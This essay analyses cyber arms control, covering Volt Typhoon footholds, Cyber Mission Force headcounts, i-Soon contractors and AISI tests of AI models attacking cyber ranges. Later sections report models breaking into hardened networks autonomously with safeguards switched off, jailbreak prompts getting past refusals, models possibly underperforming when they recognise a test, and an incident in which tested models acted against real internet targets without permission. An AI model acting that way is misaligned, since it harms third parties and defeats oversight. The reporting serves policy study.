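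China denies that it carries out such attacks. Its officials have usually blamed Volt Typhoon's break-ins on a criminal group, according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. But at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the break-ins to American support for Taiwan. In the passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, they did not directly say that China was responsible, but American officials took their remarks as confirmation. This account of the meeting comes only from the American side.

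In August 2026, the United States seized web domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used against American infrastructure. A spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the accusation lacked evidence and accused the NSA of prepositioning a capability to disrupt the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. He also complained that Washington had never responded to this charge, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

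The American press has also reported US access to networks abroad. In June 2019, the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly for use in a conflict. President Trump said the story was untrue. In 2016, the newspaper had described Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war followed. The preparations included putting implants in Iranian networks. Both reports relied heavily on unnamed officials, so the details are uncertain, but they give other governments reason to suspect the United States as well as China.

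### Why nobody can declare a foothold

A country can declare a missile base without losing it, because the base is on its own territory and the other side can't remove it, but declaring a foothold in another country's network lets the victim remove it. If China told Washington that it could get into a certain water company, the company would change its passwords and replace the hacked device, and China would lose its access. China would also be admitting that its officials had broken American law.

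There may be no object to declare. An inspector who visited the water company would find the company's own administration tools and its employees' accounts, and one who visited the hackers might find a username and a password.

If the Americans in Geneva understood the remarks correctly, China in effect declared that it had access, without revealing where. A state probably can't admit much more than that without losing the access. The admission may be useful as a threat, but the other side can't use it to count the footholds.

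### A limit of ten footholds

Suppose China and the United States agreed to keep no more than ten footholds each in the other's infrastructure. They would first have to define a foothold. One administrator's password at a managed service provider, a firm that runs other companies' computers, may open the networks of 200 customers. That could count as one foothold, or as 201 if the provider and each customer were counted separately. If it counted as one, both sides would break into service providers, as Volt Typhoon already does, and ten footholds could reach 2,000 companies.

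China would then have to declare its ten. If it named the networks, American investigators would shut the hackers out of all ten, so the limit would in effect be zero. They would also search the victims' records for the flaws and methods the hackers had used, which would make new access harder to get. If China declared only the number, that would be as hard to check as a total count of exploits.

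Proving a violation would also force the United States to reveal footholds it had found. If China declared 10 footholds but had 30, and American investigators had found 14, they would have to show China at least 11 of them to prove the violation. China would then know which of its methods the Americans could detect, and if they showed all 14, it would also know that the other 16 were probably safe. If the Americans showed nothing, China could deny the charge.

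The agreement would also have to let China keep its ten permitted footholds in American networks. American officials who found one would have to tell the power company to leave the intruders alone, which no government could defend to its voters. But if the United States could remove any intruders it found, a permitted foothold would have hardly any advantage over a forbidden one.

A private comparison, like the one Reinhold and colleagues propose for exploits, would not solve this. China could enter its ten footholds, the United States could enter the ones it had found, and the system could report only whether any American entry was missing from China's list. But the United States could enter a single company without knowing whether China had access to it. If the system reported nothing missing, that company would be on China's list. By testing its utilities one at a time, the United States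 could find all ten footholds.

### Searching one's own networks

The United States may not need a declaration, because the footholds are in American networks, where Americans can look for them. This would be unilateral verification, like watching missile bases by satellite. It avoids the main problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, since no foreign inspector sees anything secret. It also intrudes on nobody, unlike spying on the other side's hackers to check what they are doing.

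Finding the break-ins that CISA and Lumen describe did not require China's permission. Lumen's warnings led victims to investigate, and the investigations uncovered zero-days that vendors could then fix. Lumen could help partly because a telecoms company can follow suspicious traffic between many networks, while each victim sees only its own network.

But the searches were slow. Bamber and Shelley date Volt Typhoon's break-ins from mid-2021, yet a foothold that was at least five years old in February 2024 must date from early 2019 or earlier. Some victims therefore had intruders for years before anyone noticed the group. These are only the cases that investigators found, and the best-hidden footholds may have lasted longer. Horka told Kapko that Lumen's observations are not "a complete census", so the share of footholds found is unknown.

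Evicting the hackers has been hard too. After US authorities disrupted the KV-botnet, Volt Typhoon relied more heavily on Silent Train, and Horka says there is no single network to take down. The group also returns to the same organizations, often over several years. Changing one stolen password does not lock the hackers out if they have already copied the whole password database.

These intrusions are hard to find partly because they leave few traces. Antivirus software won't flag an ordinary login with a valid password. The hackers delete selected records, and some victims are small organizations with limited security that may not have kept good records. A search can therefore prove that hackers were in a network much more easily than it can show that they weren't.

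Even a poor search could help enforce a complete ban, because searchers will probably find at least one foothold if the other side keeps many. If they have an independent 5 percent chance of finding each foothold and the other side has 50, the chance of finding at least one is 92 percent. If the other side has three, the chance is 14 percent. Searches could therefore expose a campaign on Volt Typhoon's scale, though probably not a few well-chosen footholds. A limit of ten is far harder to enforce this way, because searchers would need to find at least 11. With 50 footholds and the same 5 percent chance of finding each, the chance of that is less than one in 10,000. Real discoveries would not be independent, since one often leads investigators to others, but a ban would still be much easier to check than a limit.

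*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) proposes something close to a partial ban. The United States would declare that it no longer tolerates hackers' access to systems that have no espionage value, where access is useful only for harming civilians. Presence alone would break the rule, so nobody would have to prove what the hackers intended. The United States would respond to violations with measures such as stricter enforcement against Chinese imports.

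This rule is a better idea than a numerical limit because it needs no declarations or agreed unit. Its weak point is the phrase "no espionage value". Telecoms companies clearly have such value, so the rule would not protect them, and China could argue that a water company supplying a naval base does too. Investigators would still have to show who was behind a break-in, which Silent Train's chains make difficult. If the rule were mutual, the United States would have to give up any footholds in other countries' power grids, and those countries would have to rely on their own searches to check that it had.

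## The US Cyber Mission Force: capability as people and organization

Volt Typhoon's access depends less on malware than on people who can study a network and stay in it unnoticed. A treaty could try to limit such people instead of their code, since people have names and salaries and can't be copied. The Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out operations for US Cyber Command, is a good test of this idea because the United States has published a lot about its size.

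### 133 teams

The Department of Defense planned to have 133 Cyber Mission Force teams by 2018. C4ISRNET's *Here's how DoD organizes its cyber warriors* lists the number of teams of each type, and the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) describes what the teams do.

| Type of team | Number | Share | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber protection | 68 | 51% | Defending military networks |
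| Combat mission | 27 | 20% | Operations for military commanders |
| Support | 25 | 19% | Analysis and planning for combat and national mission teams |
| National mission | 13 | 10% | Watching foreign hackers and blocking their attacks on the country |

Only the 27 combat mission teams do mostly offensive work, according to DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology. The national mission teams are harder to classify because their headquarters oversees both attack and defence. Counting them as offensive brings the total to 40, and adding the support teams brings it to 65. By any of these counts, at least half the force is defensive.

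In 2021, the Secretary of Defense ordered 14 more teams by September 2028. A Cyber Command spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2025 that 12 of them existed, but would not say what type they were or how many each service had received. A rival therefore could not tell whether the number of combat mission teams had risen from 27 to 39 or stayed the same.

The number of people seems to have fallen while the number of teams grew. The force had about 6,200 people in 2018. The figures in GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit for Congress, add up to 5,113 at the end of 2024, plus 87 contractors. If there were about 145 teams by then, the average team had shrunk from 47 people to 35. Some of the difference may arise because GAO counted only filled positions. The number of teams is also uncertain. GAO lists 62 Army teams, although the Army started with 41 and the whole force was due to gain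 only 14. The 62 may include reserve units.

In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Cyber Command's commander told the Senate that the force met its readiness standards but was "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". In June 2026, a commission set up by the think tank CSIS and another research group also found the force's structure insufficient and recommended a separate cyber service with about 20,000 active-duty personnel.

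### What outsiders can see

Satellite photographs show a missile base clearly but reveal little about a cyber team in an office. Even up close, a team that defends networks looks much the same as one that attacks them.

The force's most visible work is defensive. Rudd reports more than two dozen missions in 2025 in which Americans searched partner countries' networks for intruders, often publishing the malware they found. He also says Cyber Command took part in the US operation in Venezuela, but he doesn't say what its teams did there.

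In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that security companies published quite a few reports on Western hacking about a decade ago but have published hardly any since. He suggests that they see little of it because they mostly protect Western clients, while Western governments mostly hack targets elsewhere. They may also be reluctant to expose a government that is a customer.

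### Smeets's five elements

Smeets began his book *No Shortcuts* by asking why so few of the many states with cyber commands seemed to carry out disruptive attacks. Part of his answer is that a working force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and a suitable organization. A treaty could try to limit any of these.

People are the easiest part of a cyber force to count, but their number is a poor measure of what they can do. Smeets told the podcast Hear This Idea that a count of F-35 and F-16 jets gives a rough idea of an air force's strength, whereas a count of hackers, whether 50 or 500, means little without knowledge of their skills. Those skills also fade, so a unit that carried out a difficult operation might be unable to repeat it ten years later, even with the same staff.

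Smeets calls exploits "perhaps the least important component" because most military operations use flaws that vendors already know about. He cites Jason Healey's estimate that the US government kept probably dozens of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016. If it kept 30 a year and they lasted RAND's average of 6.9 years, its stock would settle at about 200. The ceiling of 200 exploits discussed earlier might then have required no cuts to the US stock, and it would have left all the country's cyber teams in place.

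The argument is strongest for operations against a network the attackers know well. It is weaker for worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which Smeets agrees would probably have done less widespread damage without the leaked American exploits.

Tools are the supporting programs that make an exploit usable, according to a review of the book in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator (2023). They are as hard to limit as exploits, and Volt Typhoon needed very few tools of its own.

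Some infrastructure is more visible than the rest. The servers used in an operation may disappear within hours, as in Silent Train. A list of targets is just a file. Smeets mentions a GCHQ database of computers used by network engineers and system administrators around the world. Cyber ranges are easier to notice because large ones are expensive. Smeets told Hear This Idea that many European ranges cost a few million, while the US Army was investing a billion in one. A treaty could cap spending on ranges, but that would also restrict defenders' training. Inspectors who watched an exercise might learn which foreign systems the hosts were practising against.

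Laws and public orders reveal some of how a cyber force is organized, though a treaty can't count organization. Smeets looks at whether a cyber command may operate in peacetime and how closely it works with the intelligence services. The Netherlands has a respected intelligence service but has never deployed its cyber command independently. In the United States, Rudd heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, so a cap on Cyber Command alone would still leave him with the NSA's large staff of hackers.

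The elements can also partly replace one another. Skill can make up for the lack of a zero-day, and better tools can make up for a shortage of operators. A treaty would therefore have to limit several elements at once to have much effect.

### A cap on headcount

A limit on cyber personnel would first need a definition of who counts. When GAO asked the Defense Department for a list of its cyber organizations and staff, officials said they had no system that kept such a list. GAO sent questionnaires to 134 organizations and then found 360 more that conducted or supported cyber operations.

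The auditors counted 60,763 military and civilian personnel in organizations that conduct cyber operations, plus 9,501 contractors. They left out special operations forces, whose numbers are classified, and at least 3,000 positions, mainly on Navy ships, because the Defense Department could not reliably identify everyone who did cyber work in other kinds of unit. The audit took almost two years with the department's cooperation, and foreign inspectors would probably get less help.

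Whether the United States complied with a cap of 10,000 people would depend largely on the definition. The Cyber Mission Force would be well under the cap. All the organizations aligned with Cyber Command together have 14,542 people and would exceed it, and the full count would be six times the cap. The full count would also be a poor measure of offensive strength, because about 20,000 of the people in it work in Air Force communications squadrons that run and secure networks. Smeets makes a similar point about Germany's cyber command, which looks large but consists mostly of IT staff.

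A cap on offensive staff alone would be closer to the purpose of a treaty, but governments could reassign defenders. If the United States moved a quarter of its 68 protection teams to offensive work, its combat mission teams would increase from 27 to 44 without anyone joining the force. The change would take time. Smeets says some countries train operators for at least a year, though others have tried to do it in six weeks. Inspectors might not notice the change, because they would see the same people at the same desks.

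A cap would also encourage governments to replace average staff with better ones. Rudd already wants to "overmatch quantity with quality". If one expert can do the work of five beginners, 1,000 experts match 5,000 beginners.

A worse side effect is possible if the limit counts a cyber command's lawyers and the specialists who estimate the harm an attack may do to bystanders. A government could dismiss them to make room for more hackers. Negotiators could exempt these jobs, but then a government could give hackers the exempt titles.

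### i-Soon's employees

On 16 February 2024, somebody published more than 570 files, images and chat messages from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the government. The leak included lists of employees, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 2*, an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV. *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 1* describes a company presentation that advertised more than 70 people in a research team, three "penetration teams" and a support team. The presentation was sales material, so the company may have exaggerated.

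The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which prosecutors made public in March 2025, says i-Soon at times had over 100 employees. It alleges that they worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and police ministries, and that the bureaus paid between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each hacked email inbox. Sometimes a bureau chose the target, and sometimes i-Soon hacked someone on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data.

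A count of Chinese soldiers or officials would miss all these employees. A treaty could include contractors, but i-Soon had many customers. China's total would rise by 4,300 if all 43 bureaus declared the company's 100 employees, and by zero if each bureau assumed that another had declared them.

Job titles would not help much, because i-Soon's internal documents called its hacking "penetration testing", although the targets had not agreed to it. The company also trained police officers to hack and sold them hacking software, but a headcount would probably list them only as police. After leaving i-Soon, one defendant sent deceptive emails to about 63 accounts at the US Commerce Department and one of its agencies, according to the indictment.

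China also has a reason not to declare such companies. The FBI (2025) says that they and freelance hackers give the government "a layer of plausible deniability". Outsiders know this much about i-Soon's staff largely because of a leak and a criminal investigation, and the indictment describes the company as part of an extensive network of private contractors.

The United States uses contractors too. GAO found only 87 contractors in the Cyber Mission Force's teams, but 6,285 in all the organizations aligned with Cyber Command. If a treaty capped only government staff, both countries could hire more contractors.

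Criminals are even harder to include. Rudd says Russia encourages, or at least tolerates, criminal hackers who indirectly serve its purposes. They need not be on a government payroll, and Russia may not know how many there are. A treaty could require Russia to prosecute them, but it could hardly include them in Russia's headcount.

### Budgets, schools and commands

Headcounts and budgets can still reveal large changes. The Defense Department's budget request for 2027 includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. Recruitment campaigns are public because they have to reach applicants. GAO names the services' main cyber training schools, and Rudd has announced a new centre for advanced training. A rival that follows such information for several years can see whether the American force is growing, even if the rival can't tell how good that force is.

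Budget figures also depend on which activities they cover. The department requested $14.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in 2025, but this category also includes cybersecurity and research. Comparing it with the $7.7 billion for 2027 would wrongly suggest that spending had almost halved. Costs differ between countries too, and a government can hide spending in another ministry's budget. Budgets are therefore better for following one country over time than for comparing two.

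This kind of information is useful for confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce suspicion without necessarily limiting weapons. Governments exchange information, explain their military doctrines and set up ways to contact each other in a crisis. *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes how European states developed these measures during the Cold War. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts recommended voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace, including greater transparency. The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017.

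A state can declare the structure of its cyber command much more safely than it can declare an exploit or a foothold. If the United States tells China how many combat mission teams it has, China can't use the number to stop those teams. A state could still lie, but if it declared 27 teams while building ten new training schools, other states would have reason to doubt the declaration.

### AI agents and the link between staff and output

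Headcount would be an even poorer measure if AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, did much of the operators' work. Rudd says that Cyber Command uses AI for purposes including collecting information, detecting threats and exploiting systems, and that many of its pilot projects already affect operations. He says adversaries use AI for similar purposes, and DeSombre Bernsen reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were using it in cyber operations.

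None of this shows how many people AI has replaced. Rudd still considered his force too small in April 2026, so AI had evidently not made up for the shortage. Tests of AI models on simulated networks give a better idea of which work the models could take over.

Ordinary software had already weakened the link between staff and output. One i-Soon product could manage access to several victims' email accounts at once. AI agents could weaken that link much further. If a cap allowed 2,000 operators and each went from 2 operations a year to 10, the total would rise from 4,000 to 20,000. The real increase might be smaller, because people would still have to choose targets and approve attacks. But a government could let agents make more of these decisions, and a cap on staff would give it a reason to do so.

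## GPT-6.2 Astra on a test network: measuring what an AI model can do

If AI agents take over more of the operators' work, a treaty might limit what the models can do instead of how many people use them. Inspectors would need to measure how well a model attacks networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release, measures this on test networks called cyber ranges. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that two models from the American company OpenAI broke into AISI's hardest range in every run they completed, with no human help.

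### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. On earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. The purpose, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether a model can discover and use a route on its own.

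*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run security software. Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but without a user account. The testers gave it only the goal of obtaining the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research section. On a Windows network, that hash is often enough to log in as the administrator.

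GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The five-hour figure in the title of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) comes from the fastest run, which cost about $50.

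According to AISI, besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it worked badly on simulated computers, and the machines had only the patches released before September 2026.

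The models also had a head start that AISI did not intend. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no password. This put them roughly where Volt Typhoon's hackers are just after getting past a firewall, so the test measured how well the models moved through a network more than how well they got into one. AISI plans to test the two skills separately on the next version of the range.

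In other ways the range may have been harder than a real network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range had no cloud systems and no real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in. The models could not trick an employee into giving up a password, for example.

### The first success, in April

No model had completed any of AISI's ranges until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, on a smaller range called The Last Ones. An attack on this range takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

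The Last Ones had weak defences and a planted route. By November, two models were succeeding every time on Zero Energy, a network with much better defences and no planted route. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results. But AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for longer, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

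### A repeatable score

For arms control, the main advantage of such a test is that testers can repeat it. Stuxnet attacked one plant, and analysts still disagree about how much damage it did. AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra in the same position 12 times, and the model succeeded every time. If its true success rate under those conditions were below about 78 percent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than one in twenty.

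A test also reveals less than an inspection of code. An inspector has to read an exploit to learn what it does, and his reading it can make it worthless. But he can learn that a model can break into a network by watching it succeed, without receiving the model's file. He would probably see some of the attack methods the model had found, which the developer's government might not want a rival to have. Still, the model can look for other methods, so the loss would be smaller than with an exploit.

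AISI also has a measure closer to a unit, the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

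The time horizon works badly for the strongest models, because AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not find the limit of its ability. Models have also reached the maximum score on other tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about OpenAI's published figures, reports that the model scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench test but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A treaty threshold based on the first version would already be useless for comparing new models.

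Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more pessimistic about measuring AI. They note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, such as the neutron counts used to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting possible harm in advance, and that attempts to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings are not yet mature enough to convince everyone. AISI's results partly counter this argument, since testing on a range can show that a model is dangerous before anyone uses it in an attack. But unlike the neutron count, which depended on the missile, a model's score depends on both the model and everything the testers set up around it.

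### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that people use to bring out what a model can do. One of the tools is the scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. A model's latent capability is whatever it could do with better elicitation than anyone has tried.

The clearest evidence that elicitation matters comes from AISI's time-horizon tests. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and AISI normally allows 2.5 million of them per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with this limit, and all six every time when AISI removed it. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps them because without the limit the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

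AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and it expects that a larger budget would improve the results further. The newest models gain the most from extra tokens. The Decoder describes AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones, in which older models such as GPT-4o soon stop improving while the curves for the newest ones climb steeply past a million tokens. Testing with a small budget can therefore make an old model and a new one look much more alike than they are.

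The token budget probably mattered even more on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it about 3 percent of the way through. With that limit, the model might have scored zero instead of 12 out of 12.

Scores also change when the developer changes the model but keeps the name. Some weeks after its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. This difference could be luck, because two models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that simulation, so its failure was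 little evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery.

Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it broke into a hardened network in every completed run. These results may not conflict, because the targets were different and AISI's range had the router mistake and the missing Windows protection.

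Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. On Zero Energy, where nobody was watching, Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed. That difference might be smaller on a network with an active security team.

### Fifty attempts at 5 percent

An attacker who fails can often try again. If the attempts are independent, the formula used for captured exploits gives a model with a 5 percent chance per attempt about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

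| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, fifty attempts would cost $8,400. A model that looks unreliable in a test may therefore be good enough for a government, or for a criminal who can afford that many attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognize success. That is easy on Zero Energy, because a stolen password hash either works or doesn't. It is much harder if the model writes a plan for sabotaging a power station and the attacker has no replica to test it on. If each of fifty plans had a 5 percent chance of working, two or three would work on average, but the attacker would not know which.

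The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance against any target, while another always beats one target in 20 and never beats the rest. Both score 5 percent on average. After 50 attempts on the same target, the first has a 92 percent chance of having succeeded, but the second still has only 5 percent. Testers can tell them apart only by attacking each target many times. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since a model that misunderstands a network once may well misunderstand it again.

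On a live network, a failed attempt can also get the attacker noticed and locked out for good. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance of eventually succeeding falls from 92 percent to about 34 percent. Attackers can avoid much of this risk by practising on their own copy of the target, as Stuxnet's developers did.

Because a model can be run many times, failing a test is also weak evidence that it is safe. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 54 percent chance of failing all 12 runs of a test as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it would probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts. AISI accordingly treats GPT-5.6 Sol's failures with caution, noting that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

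### What an honest developer could declare

Suppose a treaty banned models that can solve Zero Energy, and every developer had to declare its models' scores. OpenAI could honestly declare that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. If a better scaffold let Sol solve it a year later, the declaration would be out of date, even though nobody had trained or altered the model and a hash of its file would still match.

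The underlying difficulty is that capability is the best result over every possible method of elicitation. If *s*(*m*, *e*) is the score of model *m* with method *e*, its capability is

*C*(*m*) = max *s*(*m*, *e*), over all *e*

A test tries only one or a few methods. It can prove that *C* is at least as high as the score, but not that *C* is no higher, because nobody can try methods that haven't been invented yet. AISI, quoted by Thesis9, describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". An arms limit sets a ceiling, so checking compliance requires an upper bound on *C*, which a test can't provide.

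OpenAI could not tell at first whether GPT-6 Astra met the company's own threshold for a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, even though it had the model, its training records and as much computing time as it wanted to use. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find and develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Before releasing the model, OpenAI wrote that early test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level. It later rated the model Critical, and AISI's results support that rating.

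A treaty could adopt the same cautious rule and treat a model as over the limit unless its developer can show that it isn't. That would be safer than trusting a low score. But if no test can show this, the rule would gradually cover almost every capable model, including many harmless ones.

Negotiators could instead fix the conditions, for example at 100 million tokens, ten attempts and a named scaffold. Scores would then be comparable, and a developer could truthfully declare them, but attackers would not have to keep to these conditions. Fixed conditions would also become outdated, much like the cap on electricity that Reinhold and Reuter discuss. Both Astra models scored 100 percent on Zero Energy, but the newer one did so at 39 percent of the cost, so the same money now buys more than twice as many attempts.

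Counting partial progress would help. On a pass-or-fail test, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on The Last Ones, although it got halfway on average. A limit set at half the steps would leave some margin for later improvements in elicitation, though nobody knows how large the margin should be. The test would also have to stay secret, since a developer who knew the network could train a model to do well or badly on it. A model may also underperform when it recognizes that it is being tested.

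Stored exploits mostly lose value as vendors find and patch the flaws they use. A stored model can become more useful over a year because better elicitation, including tools written by other people, draws more out of it. But defenders also patch their networks, often with the help of AI, so a model that could break into the Zero Energy network as it stood in November might fail against the same network after a year of patches.

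A score for a model working alone also excludes the effect of human help. AISI notes that human guidance could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. An inspector interested in a military hacking unit would most want to know this, because the unit's skilled staff could take over when the model got stuck.

### One model, two products

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

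A treaty would have to decide whether Fable and Mythos are one model or two. An inspector might give Fable a low score because it refused to attack anything, and Mythos a high score because it was very good at hacking. Both scores would describe the products correctly, but a limit on capability would have to use the higher one, since Anthropic holds the underlying model whichever product it sells. New START dealt with a similar problem by requiring nuclear and non-nuclear versions of the same heavy bomber to look different, but an outsider can't tell by looking at a data centre which version of a model is running there.

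OpenAI also keeps a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users, and says it makes Astra refuse more kinds of cyber request from accounts it considers high-risk. AISI measured its scores with the safeguards off, so they don't describe what an ordinary customer gets. They are closer to what OpenAI itself has, or what a government would have if it could order OpenAI to remove the safeguards.

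Safeguards are useful but imperfect against customers. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But OpenAI monitors accounts and could stop a customer who kept trying, and a single answer would fall far short of a completed attack. A state that runs its own model would not be subject to this monitoring.

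### Who would notice a test

Like a trial of a cyber weapon, a test of an AI model emits no signal that another country could detect. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. Twelve runs at a median of $168 cost roughly $2,000 in model usage, too little to stand out in any government's budget. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, and the public learned of the runs on 1 December because AISI chose to publish.

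Testers don't need unusual equipment either. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and can run many ranges at once for a customer. A government could buy such a service to test a model for use in attacks or to train its own defenders, and the order would look much the same.

AISI is more open than most organizations in its position would be, but it still publishes some results late or only in passing. It made its November 2025 and February 2026 estimates of the doubling time internally and published them later. It has also mentioned internal tests from 2025, in which models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones. A military laboratory with the same results would have had little reason to publish them.

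Occasionally a test leaves traces outside the test environment. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a challenge in July 2026 that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, a model acted on the live internet against real people and organizations without permission. Most of these runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets could in principle have noticed something, but without AISI's disclosure they would have had trouble recognizing it as part of a government test.

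A country therefore has to rely on published scores, spies or accidents to learn what a rival's models can do. It has a better chance of noticing that the rival is training a large model, because that takes a very large computing site.

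## A frontier training run and the file it leaves behind

To train a large AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The chips also turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. When training ends, the parameters are saved in a file known as the model's weights. A rival has a good chance of noticing a large training site but is very unlikely to see where the file goes.

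### From cooling towers to chips

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the group estimated Horinger's capacity from outside.

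They started with the cooling equipment. From satellite images, they identified the type, size and number of cooling units and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. Buildings in all three zones of the site look nearly identical, but those in the north have few cooling towers and so probably contain no powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

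They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghost images of the fans showed that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, also cites cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running.

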